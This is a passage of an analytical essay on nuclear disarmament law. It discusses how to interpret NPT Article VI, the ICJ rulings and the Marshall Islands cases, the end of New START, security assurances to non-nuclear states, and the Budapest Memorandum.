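Russia and the United States missed the CWC's deadline, but Article VI of the NPT sets no date for disarmament, so governments disagree about what would count as breaking it. If the article requires only honest talks, the five nuclear-weapon states could comply for decades without giving up their weapons, but if it requires actual disarmament, they are very late.

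### Talks or results?

Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for non-proliferation, defended the narrow reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He first argues that members undertake "to pursue" negotiations, and that a government can honestly pursue an agreement without getting one, perhaps because the other side is insincere. The drafters wrote prohibitions in Articles I and II, so they knew how to require a result. India and Egypt pushed unsuccessfully for specific disarmament steps in 1965. The American negotiator Gerard Smith later said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

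The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, read the article more strictly in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that it would generally be illegal, but the court could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake. The judges also found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations (International Court of Justice, 1996). In its reasoning, the court described Article VI as an obligation "to achieve a precise result". The American, British, Chinese, French and Russian judges all voted for the finding.

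Ford thinks the court got this wrong and should not have ruled on it at all. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and nobody had asked the court about Article VI. One of the judges, Stephen Schwebel, called that part of the opinion a "dictum", meaning a remark on a matter not in dispute. This objection is only partly convincing, since the court put the finding in its formal reply and voted on it. Ford's other criticism is harder to answer. No state can conclude a treaty alone, so the court's reading is little help in judging one government's conduct. If Britain negotiated sincerely and Russia walked out, there would be no treaty, but Britain would hardly be at fault.

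Defenders of the court rely on the principle of good faith. In remarks published in July 2026 by PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on disarmament, a speaker argued that this principle requires states to work sincerely towards the objectives they have agreed. On this view, decades without a result are evidence that at least one state has not been trying. The political scientist Scott Sagan takes a middle position. He thinks the five nuclear-weapon states promised a good-faith effort rather than complete disarmament, and that critics should judge the effort.

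Sagan's version seems the most usable. It fits both the text and what the negotiators expected. Harries records that Mulley, the British minister, told the Geneva committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". Mulley's government had refused to make non-proliferation conditional on specific cuts, but it evidently thought cuts would follow.

Ford also points out that hardly any government is pursuing general and complete disarmament, which covers conventional weapons too. He argues that most of the NPT's members are therefore in breach by the standard that critics apply to the United States. This is a fair point about the article's third goal, but a weaker one about nuclear disarmament, because most members have no nuclear weapons to negotiate away.

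### The Marshall Islands cases

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons after the Second World War, sought a binding ruling by filing cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. According to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the law firm Fietta, six of them (China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) had not accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance and did not consent to these cases. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had to answer, and of these only Britain belongs to the NPT.

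On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the case against Britain without considering whether Britain had complied. The court can decide only disputes that already exist, and a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other side opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied on a speech its delegate gave at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, accusing nuclear-armed states of "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the majority answered that Britain had not attended, that the conference's subject was the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and that the speech did not specify anything Britain had done wrong.

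The judges split eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, cast the deciding vote. The Indian and Pakistani cases failed by nine votes to seven, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that campaigns for disarmament. One dissenting opinion found evidence that a dispute with Britain was emerging before the case began. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over the International Court of Justice in 1996, was among the dissenters.

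The Marshall Islands lost on a point of procedure, so the judgment neither clears Britain nor weakens the 1996 opinion. But the case shows how hard Article VI is to enforce. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states could decline to appear, and Britain won before the court examined its record.

### What the five promised, and what happened

Review conferences have tried to turn the general duty to disarm into checkable steps. The 1995 conference adopted a short programme when it extended the treaty permanently. In 2000 members agreed on thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a 64-point action plan that also covered non-proliferation and civil nuclear energy, as IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts. All five nuclear-weapon states joined the consensus each time.

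| Promise | When | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests | 1995; early entry into force promised in 2000 and 2010 | The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force; nine states still have to ratify it, including China, Russia and the United States |
| A treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons | 1995, 2000 and 2010 | No treaty |
| An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | 2000 and 2010 | All five still have arsenals and are modernising them |
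| Preserving the 1972 US–Soviet treaty that limited missile defences | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bringing New START, a US–Russian treaty limiting long-range weapons, into force | 2010 | In force from 2011; expired in February 2026 with no successor |
| More openness about arsenals | 2000 and 2010 | Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its numbers; official US and Russian data ended with New START |

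The thirteen steps were political promises. Ford argues that they created no new legal duty, because the 2000 conference could have adopted an agreed interpretation of Article VI but did not. He is probably right about the law. But the five nuclear-weapon states were themselves willing to describe these steps as progress, and by that measure they have done poorly. The United States changed its policy first. After the attacks of September 2001, it turned its attention from disarmament to stopping other countries' weapons programmes, and by the 2005 conference it had distanced itself from commitments it had accepted five years earlier.

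The nuclear-weapon states have a weak record on their disarmament commitments, and the test ban is the best part of it. Although the treaty is not in force, its monitoring system works, and North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. But this restraint now looks less secure. The United States accuses China of conducting a secret test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. At the 2026 review conference, the United States tried to remove support for the test ban from the draft outcome document. Most other members resisted and kept it in (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

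Harries warned in 2015 that the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons would lose credibility if progress came to seem permanently stalled. His examples were the test ban and the treaty on nuclear material, and neither has moved forward in the eleven years since.

### Fewer warheads, but more usable ones

The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. In January 2026 it had about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. This fall of more than four-fifths is the nuclear-weapon states' best evidence that they have kept their promise. Ford called the American record of compliance excellent because of such cuts. He added that Washington and Moscow had done far more about nuclear disarmament than their critics had done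 about the article's other goals.

The total includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. Russia and the United States each have more than 1,000 of these. Excluding these retired warheads, military stockpiles hold about 9,745 warheads for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier. Of these, about 4,012 are on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice.

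So the total number of warheads is still falling while the usable stockpile grows. Kristensen and Korda explain that the total is now falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and that the two countries are dismantling fewer each year. New warheads may soon outnumber those being dismantled, and then the total would rise too.

The usable stockpile is the better measure of what Article VI is about, because a retired warhead awaiting dismantlement poses little threat. But a one-year increase of 130 warheads is weak evidence of an arms race. Part of it reflects new information about Russian forces that may have existed before, and all the figures are estimates. The long decline was also real. The United States and Russia took tens of thousands of weapons out of service, which is more than any other states have done for nuclear disarmament. But most of that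 happened after the Cold War ended, and it is weak evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states are making an effort now.

#### New weapons for old

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and some of its bombers. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era systems and is testing new ones such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, and it plans to buy American aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs.

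Article VI does not forbid any of this, and a government that plans to disarm eventually might still want safe and reliable weapons until then. Replacing old weapons also doesn't have to increase their number. The planning dates are stronger evidence of intent. The new American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over budget, so the air force will have to keep the old one until at least 2050. A government that expected to negotiate an end to these weapons within a generation would have less reason to spend so much on replacing them.

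China is the clearest case of growth. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal rose from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025 and expect it to keep growing over the next decade. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though not all of them hold missiles. It used to store its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime, but may have begun keeping a few of them on missiles.

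China replies that its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. This is true, and will stay true for some time. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has in its stockpile today, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. But a country with a smaller arsenal can still take part in an arms race, and the duty to seek an early end to the race applies to China as much as to the others.

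### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, mainly those on long-range missiles. It expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association notes that the two countries now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. The treaty never covered short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Its expiry did not itself add any warheads, but either side may now move stored warheads onto missiles beyond the old limit.

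Each government blames the other. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was such a deal, it led to no new treaty. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told RIA Novosti that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

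Moscow's position has been hard to follow. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The next day, in remarks carried by Kommersant, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks, whether with Washington alone or with China as well.

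The Shenzhen declaration set no limits or timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration may still be useful, since the three governments had never met this way before and talks about risks could prevent an accident. But they could agree on hotlines and warnings of missile tests without removing a single warhead. The dialogue will count towards Article VI only if it leads to negotiations about the weapons themselves.

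The five could have promised such negotiations at the review conference in May. Instead, though they disagreed about almost everything else, they worked together to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the Arms Control Association, they even forced out passages that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament". The document would have had no legal force, and Article VI has obliged them to pursue such negotiations since the treaty became binding on them.

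This is hard to defend even on Ford's narrow reading. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. Russia could answer that it proposed keeping the New START limits, and the United States that it proposed talks among all five. Kimball considers the American offer so vague that it could lead to inaction. An offer is also weak evidence of good faith if the government making it expects a refusal. On the public evidence, the United States and Russia made a serious effort from the late 1980s until about 2010, when they signed New START, and none of the five is making one now.

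### "When conditions allow"

The nuclear-weapon states' main defence is that disarmament depends on security. Ford bases this argument on the NPT's preamble, where members express a desire to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear weapons. He reads this to mean that tension has to ease first, and that states without nuclear weapons share the responsibility for easing it because every country affects it. The preamble also places the final elimination of nuclear weapons under a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which nobody expects soon.

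Governments still argue this way, though they disagree about whose behaviour has to change. Ryabkov said in June that a full dialogue with Washington required, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. American officials want China to join talks because all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the review conference that the United States was trying to pass on its "special and primary responsibilities" as the owner of the largest arsenal. If Sun meant usable warheads, he was wrong, because Russia has more. The two countries together have about 83% of the world's usable warheads.

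The defence has some merit. Governments give up weapons when they think they can do without them, as the American decisions on biological and chemical weapons showed, and no state will scrap its deterrent while a rival is building one. But critics can fairly reply that the five nuclear-weapon states have never specified how low tension must be, who would measure it, or what each government would then have to do. The Americans and Soviets answered such questions about nerve gas in 1990, when they agreed on a date, a conference and a voting rule for deciding whether to destroy their last 500 tons. There is no equivalent for nuclear weapons, so a government can always conclude that the time is not right.

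The five nuclear-weapon states also help create the tensions they complain about. The United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia because Russia invaded Ukraine. China dropped its nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. History also doesn't support the claim that tensions must ease first. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first limits in 1972, during the Cold War and while American troops were still fighting in Vietnam. This is a reason to doubt the claim when governments use it to delay limits or modest cuts. The claim is stronger as an argument against eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, which no nuclear-weapon state has tried.

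China used to come closest to naming a condition, since it refused to join arms control talks until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts. President Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement before the Shenzhen meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will cut his own by 2,000. SIPRI's estimates imply that the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, so this would be more than half of them. Trump said that ten would be enough, but that such a cut was "a hard thing" for him.

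## Can states without nuclear weapons rely on promises not to be attacked with them?

Five NPT members keep nuclear weapons, which could still destroy the members that have given them up. No article of the treaty forbids the five to attack or threaten the others with these weapons. Since the 1960s, the states without nuclear weapons have therefore asked for two further promises. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, against states without them. A positive one is a promise to help those states if somebody else does. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, say in *Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1993) that the non-nuclear states have always offered to go without the bomb in return for both.

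An equal ban makes the first promise much less necessary. The CWC forbids every member to keep chemical weapons or use them against anyone, so Brazil does not need a separate pledge from France not to attack it with them. A member that cheats or a state outside the treaty could still use them, so the CWC lets members ask each other for help against a chemical attack. The BWC has a similar clause. Under the NPT, the threat also comes from members that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

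### From Resolution 255 to Resolution 984

India was the state that most wanted positive assurances. China had invaded it in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In early 1968 an Indian delegation toured the nuclear powers' capitals to ask for explicit guarantees against a Chinese nuclear threat. It didn't get them, which was one of India's reasons for not signing the NPT. West Germany, Italy and Japan already had American protection, but the Germans and Italians still worried that the treaty might outlast NATO, so they wanted it to have a limited term.

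The other non-nuclear states got Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968. It declared that the Council, and "above all" its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if a state without nuclear weapons faced nuclear aggression or the threat of it. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States promised to seek such action for any NPT member. France and India abstained.

The promise was weak because most nuclear powers could veto Security Council action against themselves. China was the exception, because Taiwan held the Chinese seat until Beijing took it over in 1971, so the promise was useful mainly against China, and only until that year. India also objected that the UN Charter already obliged the Council to protect every country, whether or not it had signed the NPT. When Ukraine and Kazakhstan asked for something like an alliance in 1992, the American secretary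 of state, James Baker, referred them to the 1968 commitment, which he said gave them "a friend in court".

Resolution 255 contained no negative assurance, because the superpowers could not agree on one. Each was reluctant to give up the option of a nuclear attack on the other's allies. In 1966 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed banning nuclear attacks on NPT members that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. This would have left West Germany unprotected, because it hosted American weapons. The United States refused, and it also wanted to remain free to use nuclear weapons first against a Warsaw Pact invasion. In early 1968 American diplomats privately suggested covering all members, including those that hosted another country's weapons. The Soviets rejected this because of the weapons in West Germany.

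In 1978 the nuclear powers began making separate pledges instead. The American pledge did not cover a state that attacked the United States, its forces or its allies while allied or associated with a nuclear power. The Soviet pledge kept Kosygin's condition. China's pledge had no conditions (Giovannini 2022, *Negative Security Assurances After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*).

The vote on extending the NPT gave the non-nuclear states more leverage. On 6 April 1995, all five nuclear-weapon states sent the UN new declarations. On 11 April, six days before the extension conference opened, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, which welcomed the declarations. For the first time, China and France joined in promising help to states attacked with nuclear weapons. The resolution also provided for the Council to recommend ways of compensating victims.

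Delegates disagreed widely about the draft, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *3514th Meeting* (1995). Hungary's delegate thought it offered "genuine guarantees". India's delegate called it discriminatory and "riddled with ifs and buts", and complained that the nuclear powers were canvassing for votes as they had canvassed for signatures in 1968. Ukraine's delegate welcomed it as a first step but would have preferred one joint declaration by the five nuclear powers, and suggested suspending the veto when the Council dealt with nuclear threats. The five did neither, so the main defect of Resolution 255 remained.

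### What each nuclear-weapon state promises now

*'All Options Are on the Table'* (Cormier and Hood, 2026) compares the pledges of all nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026. The table uses its findings for the five nuclear-weapon states. The French and Russian exceptions come from the 1995 declarations, as described in Arms Control Today's *Negative Security Assurances*.

| State | Promise | Exceptions | Legal form | Protocols ratified to nuclear-weapon-free zones |
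|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any state without them | None | Own declaration, apparently meant to bind | Latin America, South Pacific, Africa, Central Asia |
| France | Not to use them against NPT members without nuclear weapons | An attack by a state allied or associated with a nuclear-weapon state | Own declaration, which France said in 2023 was binding | The same four |
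| Russia | Not to use them against NPT members without nuclear weapons | The same as France's | Own declaration, of doubtful status | The same four |
| Britain | Not to use or threaten to use them against NPT members that keep their non-proliferation obligations | May review the promise if weapons of mass destruction or new technologies pose a threat | Own declaration, long described as political and now ambiguous | The same four |
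| United States | The same as Britain's | The 2018 text reserves a right to change it as non-nuclear means of strategic attack develop | Own declaration, which the United States has said does not bind | Latin America only; it has signed the other three |

Military doctrines have changed faster than the pledges. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), Russia's 2024 doctrine lowered the declared threshold for using nuclear weapons and formally extended nuclear protection to Belarus. The Trump administration has suggested that it will not conduct a nuclear posture review, so the book reprints parts of the 2018 review.

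Britain and the United States exclude members that break their non-proliferation obligations from their promises, and they judge for themselves which members have done so. In 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, so the British and American promises presumably do not cover it. No negative assurance forbids a nuclear-armed state to attack with conventional weapons, which the United States and Israel used against Iran in February 2026.

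Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the five that the NPT recognizes, Pakistan has promised not to make nuclear threats against any state that lacks nuclear weapons. India and North Korea have made similar promises, with exceptions for some states aligned with nuclear powers. Israel has made no such promise.

#### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

The promises with the clearest legal force are regional. Five treaties ban nuclear weapons from Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each has a protocol that commits the nuclear-weapon states that ratify it not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five nuclear-weapon states have ratified the Latin American protocol. Zone members also agree to keep other countries' nuclear weapons off their territory, which the NPT does not require. Moscow had wanted the same commitment from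 West Germany.

None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT has ratified the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty. They object that the zone includes continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which could restrict the movement of their ships and aircraft. They have often added conditions when ratifying the protocols for other zones. France declared that its ratifications did not limit its right of self-defence. The British government said its promise would not cover a South Pacific or African country that attacked Britain or its allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state.

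These conditions matter little to most zone members, which have no such alliances. A bigger limitation is that the zones give the best legal protection to countries that mostly face little risk of a nuclear attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)* counts 116 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, but these do not include Ukraine, South Korea or any country in the Middle East outside Africa. The protocols also do not bind India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, because only the five NPT nuclear-weapon states can join them.

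### Do the 1995 declarations bind?

A government can bind itself without signing a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974, in a case about French nuclear tests, that a public statement creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. Supporters argue that the 1995 declarations meet this test, especially since the Security Council had endorsed them and the NPT's members relied on them when agreeing to extend the treaty.

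The United States replies that it never adopted its declaration through the procedures its constitution requires for international agreements. This is a weak answer to the court's test, which depends on what a government intended, not how it approved the statement. The reply is more useful as evidence of intention, because a government that wanted to be bound would not normally argue that it wasn't.

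Arms Control Today also argues that China and Russia cannot consider the existing pledges binding, since both support a treaty. That does not quite follow, because a government that feels bound by its own pledge could still want a treaty to bind everyone else.

The most sensible view is that each declaration has its own legal status. France has said that its 1995 promise is binding, and it calls its assurances "strong commitments" (France 2025). China has repeated the same unconditional words for decades, which Cormier and Hood take as a sign that it intends to be bound. They are unsure about Britain and the United States. In 2022 Britain, the United States and France reaffirmed their global pledges, but in the next sentence they described only their obligations under other agreements as "legally binding".

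Even if a pledge is legally binding, its exceptions still apply, and enforcing it in court would be difficult. When the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states, most declined to appear. Legal status still matters in the years before a crisis. Algeria has pointed out that a government can withdraw a unilateral statement at any time, whereas leaving a treaty normally requires notice and an explanation.

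### Why threaten a nuclear reply to gas or germs?

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1991 it promised not to use chemical weapons even in retaliation once the CWC was in force. It could then answer a chemical or biological attack only with conventional or nuclear weapons, and it chose not to rule out nuclear ones.

During the 1969 review, some American officials had already argued for relying on nuclear weapons to deter gas attacks. The equal bans thus gave nuclear weapons an additional purpose. All countries that joined the CWC gave up the option of retaliating with chemical weapons, but only some had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

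Answering a chemical attack with nuclear weapons would appear to break the 1995 promise, which made an exception for attacks carried out alongside a nuclear power but not for chemical or biological attacks. When the United States signed the protocol to the treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996, it relied on the doctrine of "belligerent reprisal", under which an otherwise illegal act may be lawful if its purpose is to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. So the American position was that a country using banned weapons could not expect others to keep their promises to it.

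Arms Control Today considers the practical effect minimal, because nearly all zone members belong to the CWC and the BWC, and a government that complained would seem to be planning to cheat. This is right about most countries. But the United States would decide who had used chemical or biological weapons, and governments can get this kind of judgment wrong, as the United States and Britain did in 2003 when they claimed that Iraq had stocks of them. The threat of nuclear retaliation is also hard to believe after a small attack. If a few shells of nerve gas killed fifty soldiers, a president would have to choose between a response far out of proportion to the attack and admitting that the threat was a bluff.

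The Obama administration largely dropped the threat in 2010, when it promised not to use nuclear weapons against any NPT member that kept its non-proliferation obligations. Trump's first administration repeated the promise in 2018 but reserved the right to change it. Britain still cites weapons of mass destruction as a reason to review its pledge, and Russia has reserved the right to respond to their use with nuclear weapons.

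### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It held the weapons but could not launch them, so some writers conclude that it gave up nothing it could have used. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025) argues that Ukraine could in time have built its own nuclear force, because it had uranium, skilled engineers and factories that made Soviet missiles. This seems right, although Ukraine was poor and the United States and Russia were both pressing it hard to disarm.

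On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Britain, Russia and the United States signed a six-clause memorandum with Ukraine, which joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar documents.

| What the three powers promised Ukraine | What happened |
|---|---|
| To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022 |
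| Not to threaten or use force against it | Russia broke this promise in 2014 and 2022 |
| Not to coerce it economically | Ukraine's supporters say Russia broke this too |
| To seek Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons | Russia made the threats itself and has a veto |
| Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies | Russia has not used them |
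| To consult if questions arose about these promises | Helped to settle a dispute over an island in 2003; Russia ignored attempts in 2014, and Ukraine says its calls in 2022 went unanswered |

None of the clauses obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* explains that American negotiators deliberately wrote "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like NATO's. The Russian and Ukrainian texts say "guarantees", but American officials had stated for the record in January 1994 that the word carried only the weaker meaning of the English "assurances".

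Soldatenko thinks the signatories left the document's legal status vague on purpose. Ukraine's parliament would not approve the NPT without guarantees in a legal document, and the nuclear powers did not want to be clearly obligated. The Ukrainian text "enters into force upon signature", as a treaty would, and Britain and the United States did not publicly object when Ukraine registered the document with the UN in 2014. Russia maintains the document is not legally binding.

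The dispute over the memorandum's legal status matters less than it seems to. As Cormier and Hood point out, the promise not to threaten or use force repeated the UN Charter, which binds every UN member. Russia was therefore breaking a binding treaty even if the memorandum was not binding, and being bound by the Charter did not stop it.

#### Did the nuclear promise fail?

Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, so Hoffman's claim that it violated every substantive commitment goes too far. Russia's nuclear threats did not clearly break the non-use clause either, since its negative assurances have never covered threats. But the threats did fall under the broader promise not to threaten force.

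Russia's restraint could reflect fear of the American reaction, pressure from China, or doubt that nuclear weapons would help it win, so it does not prove that the promise works either. The clause also has a large gap. When Russia offered Ukraine a pledge in 1993, it dropped Kosygin's condition about hosting nuclear weapons and adopted the American exception for attacks made with a nuclear-armed partner. Bunn and Timerbaev suspected that Russia was worried about Ukraine seeking American nuclear protection or joining NATO. Ukraine now fights with weapons from Britain, France and the United States, so Moscow could argue that the exception applies. The argument would be poor, since Russia started the war, but a court probably wouldn't rule on it in time.

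The war in Ukraine showed that nuclear weapons can help an aggressor even if it never detonates them. On the day of the invasion, President Putin called Russia one of the most powerful nuclear states and warned of "ominous consequences" for anyone who attacked it. Cormier and Hood read this as an unlawful threat meant to keep NATO countries from joining the war. Russia could have kept a negative assurance to Ukraine and still made such a threat against NATO.

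#### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus finished removing its nuclear weapons in November 1996. In 2022 Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus, which by June 2023 was hosting Russian nuclear weapons. Its defence minister blamed the other powers for failing to honour the Budapest guarantees. His explanation may well be a pretext, because Belarus had become dependent on Russia after the disputed election of 2020 and the Western sanctions that followed.

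Kazakhstan gave up about 1,410 warheads and nobody has invaded it. Hoffman still counts the assurance it received as a failure, because Kazakhstan's safety depends on Russian restraint and not on the Budapest Memorandum. About 80% of its oil exports pass through Russian pipelines, and in 2022 a Russian legislator threatened it with Ukraine's fate after its president refused to recognise two of that country's breakaway regions. Kazakhstan has little security of its own, but that does not mean the assurance failed. Any promise not to invade depends on the restraint of the state that makes it, and Russia has so far kept this one.

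### What does breaking a promise cost?

A promise is worth relying on if the state that made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. If Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 without ever having signed the Budapest Memorandum, Western governments would almost certainly still have imposed sanctions and sent weapons, and Finland and Sweden would still have had reason to join NATO. These were consequences of invading a neighbour, and breaking the memorandum probably added little to them.

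A state that used nuclear weapons against a country without them could expect worldwide outrage and perhaps a war with that country's allies, and it would give other governments a strong reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. It would face these consequences even if it had never promised not to attack such countries with nuclear weapons. Such promises have mostly recorded reasons for restraint that already existed. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam when its forces were being driven back, and both wars ended before it made its 1978 pledge.

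The pledges may still offer some protection in borderline cases. An adviser who opposed a nuclear strike could cite the promise, and allies could use it in peacetime to object to plans for one. A clear pledge also gives other governments a standard for condemning threats. But this benefit is a guess, because no leader is known to have wanted to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state and held back because of a pledge.

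Positive assurances have the opposite problem, because keeping them can do a state more harm than breaking them. If Russia used a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, a serious effort to help could mean war with Russia. American diplomats told the Ukrainians in 1994 that Washington would "take a strong interest" and respond to a violation, but they reportedly did not discuss how. This let the United States wait to choose a response until it knew the risks. Military alliances try to make such promises more believable by stationing troops and planning together in peacetime, which the Budapest signatories did not do.

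Giovannini has proposed several ways of making broken promises more expensive:

- The Security Council would make honouring the pledges a condition of keeping a veto.
- Every nuclear-armed state would renew an unconditional pledge each year at the UN General Assembly.
- Regional trade agreements would include the pledge, so that a nuclear threat could end the agreement.

The first proposal would address the right problem, but the five permanent members of the Security Council could block it, since no amendment to the UN Charter takes effect unless they all ratify it. The trade clause is more practical because non-nuclear states control part of what it offers. It would work best for countries with minerals or markets that nuclear powers need, but Giovannini admits that many poorer countries might prefer the trade deal without the clause. She also thinks her proposals would probably not have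 stopped Putin.

### Abandon the assurances or make them binding?

Hoffman argued in 2026 that governments should stop offering assurances like those given to Ukraine, because nobody who has watched the past decade will believe them. He wants future agreements on giving up nuclear weapons to contain binding, enforceable commitments. He also argues that the United States should refuse to conclude such an agreement unless the disarming state gets either a commitment equivalent to NATO's mutual defence clause or a timetable for joining an existing alliance.

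Public opinion gives him some support. About 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and by December 2024, 73% wanted them back. More than 70% of South Koreans favour a national nuclear arsenal, though the United States has already committed to defending them. The South Korean figure also counts against his remedy, because it suggests that even a formal alliance does not always reassure people.

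The larger difficulty is that defence guarantees are hard to provide. Hoffman concedes that such treaties would struggle in the US Senate, anger Russia and China, and rest on an alliance whose credibility is in doubt. A guarantee might be possible for one or two countries with weapons to surrender, but not for the NPT's non-nuclear members as a whole. Bunn and Timerbaev noted that promising to defend them all against nuclear attack would amount to a global military alliance, which no nuclear-weapon state wanted. Hoffman's rule would also rule out any agreement when the guarantee was unavailable, so a state might keep weapons that it would have given up for less.

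A treaty on negative assurances would demand much less, because it would not require any state to fight or disarm. It would remove the differences between the five pledges and make them harder for a new government to change. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, has asked for universal, unconditional and binding promises, and China supports negotiating them. Cormier and Hood suggest a treaty with one standard text that would forbid nuclear threats against states without nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network (2026) also recommended codifying such assurances.

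The American, British and French governments have preferred to make these promises zone by zone. They worry that a universal promise would limit their military options and weaken their protection of allies. Belarus, for example, has no nuclear weapons of its own but hosts Russian ones. If Belarus and Russia attacked together, an unconditional treaty would forbid a nuclear reply, at least against Belarusian territory. Excluding countries that host nuclear weapons would solve this for NATO, but it would also remove protection from NATO members that host American bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle the same question about West Germany in 1968.

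The Conference on Disarmament has made no more progress. It took up negative assurances in 1980 and had a committee on them from 1983 to 1994 and again in 1998, but has had none since. No member opposes the talks in principle, but the conference needs consensus even to adopt a programme of work, and it has rarely adopted one.

Hoffman and the treaty's supporters are partly talking about different dangers. He is right that a promise will not protect a country from invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour. Making the promise binding would not change this, since Russia also broke the UN Charter, which is binding. But this is a poor reason to abandon promises not to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has broken those promises, and nuclear powers give up little by keeping them. A binding treaty would modestly improve them, but it would be a mistake for any government to disarm or cancel an alliance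 because of it.

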